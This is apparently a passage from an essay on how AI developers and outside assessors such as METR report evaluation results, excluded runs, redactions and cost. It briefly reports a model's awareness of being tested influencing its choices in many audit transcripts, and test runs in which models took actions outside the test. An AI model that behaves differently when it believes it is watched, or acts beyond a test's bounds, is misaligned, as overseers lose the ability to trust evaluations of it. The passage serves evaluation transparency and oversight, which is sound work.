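The third document is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what the card discloses about the model's awareness of being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little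 or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. This is one reader's assessment, and it concerns alignment tests, not excluded runs. The complaint is similar, though, because readers know roughly how many transcripts are in doubt but can't tell how much this affects the results.

The fourth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, so there is no single set of runs to count. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Publishing that range shows readers how much the estimate depends on the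 method.

| Document | Numbers disclosed | What is missing or in doubt | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's incident report | 122 runs, 10 with actions outside the test | Runs that AISI stopped early | Not given |
| Anthropic's assessment of the incidents | About 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million | A set that the first scan missed | One more incident |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, as cheema reads it | 43% of audit transcripts affected by test awareness | How common the awareness is overall | Little or no estimate |
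| METR's assessment of Anthropic | About 15 interviews and a range of estimates | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR states whether its findings depend on it |

The documents in the table had different purposes, so the table doesn't rank them. AISI, for example, wrote its report to warn people about an incident, not to publish scores. Still, METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a better example of how to report a capability score, because it gives the time horizon under three ways of handling cheating.

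### Confidentiality, dangerous content and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish every transcript. A successful run in a biology test may contain instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and a transcript from a hacking test may describe an unfixed vulnerability. Publishing solutions also lets future models learn them, which ruins the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training, as another reason.

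These reasons apply much less to the minimum report. Learning that five runs crashed and three ended in refusals doesn't help an attacker. A developer may need to hide the name of a task group, or combine small groups so that outsiders can't work out what a task involved, but it can still publish the totals.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that are too sensitive to publish to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Anthropic did something similar with its 2025 pilot risk report. It removed passages that would have increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. It showed METR and an internal review team everything it had removed and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

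Cost is a weaker objection to publishing counts than to publishing transcripts. An evaluator who logs every launch can produce the first table above automatically. The second takes longer because someone has to write down each decision, but most evaluations need only a few rules. Storing and redacting transcripts can be expensive, but losing them can cost more, since a later researcher would have to rebuild the test and pay for the runs again. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has grown 3- to 18-fold a year.

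Developers may also worry that reporting exclusions will make them look bad. A developer that reports excluding 16% of its runs will seem less careful than one that reports nothing, even if the second excluded more. A shared reporting standard reduces this problem because leaving the exclusion rate blank then looks worse than reporting a high one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying too heavily on private checks. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". Outside experts may disagree about how to interpret a transcript, so one expert's statement that the exclusions were reasonable doesn't help others learn what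 a reasonable exclusion looks like. Run counts, however, are well suited to private verification because two people with the same log should get the same count. The exclusion rules themselves can usually be public.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to publish evidence and conclusions that Anthropic can't release in full. It requires evaluators to know how evaluations go wrong and to hold no equity in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

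Two METR projects from that autumn had very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. METR's larger assessment of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, staff surveys and interviews |
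| What Anthropic could do | Redact any part or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

More access led to more redaction because METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Lorica points out that METR's access was still limited, because it couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

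In May 2026, METR (2026) conducted an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as a negative one, which is the same mistake as recording a crashed run as a failure. In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change the result. METR called the error a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and recommended a larger sample.

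METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how an assessor can be open about private evidence. It lists the private material METR saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this material.

An assessor with this kind of access could check exclusions without publishing any transcripts. They would compare the list of launched runs with the number scored, read a random sample of the discarded runs, and publish the totals with a sentence on whether the company followed its own rules. Their agreement with the company must let them publish those totals, because the company could otherwise redact the number of discarded runs as non-public information.

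The assessor also depends on the company to produce a complete list. Until August 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It identified third-party evaluations as the biggest gap. When an outside firm runs a test on its own machines, the developer may not have the full log. The assessor then must get that firm's launch records and compare them with the model provider's record of requests.
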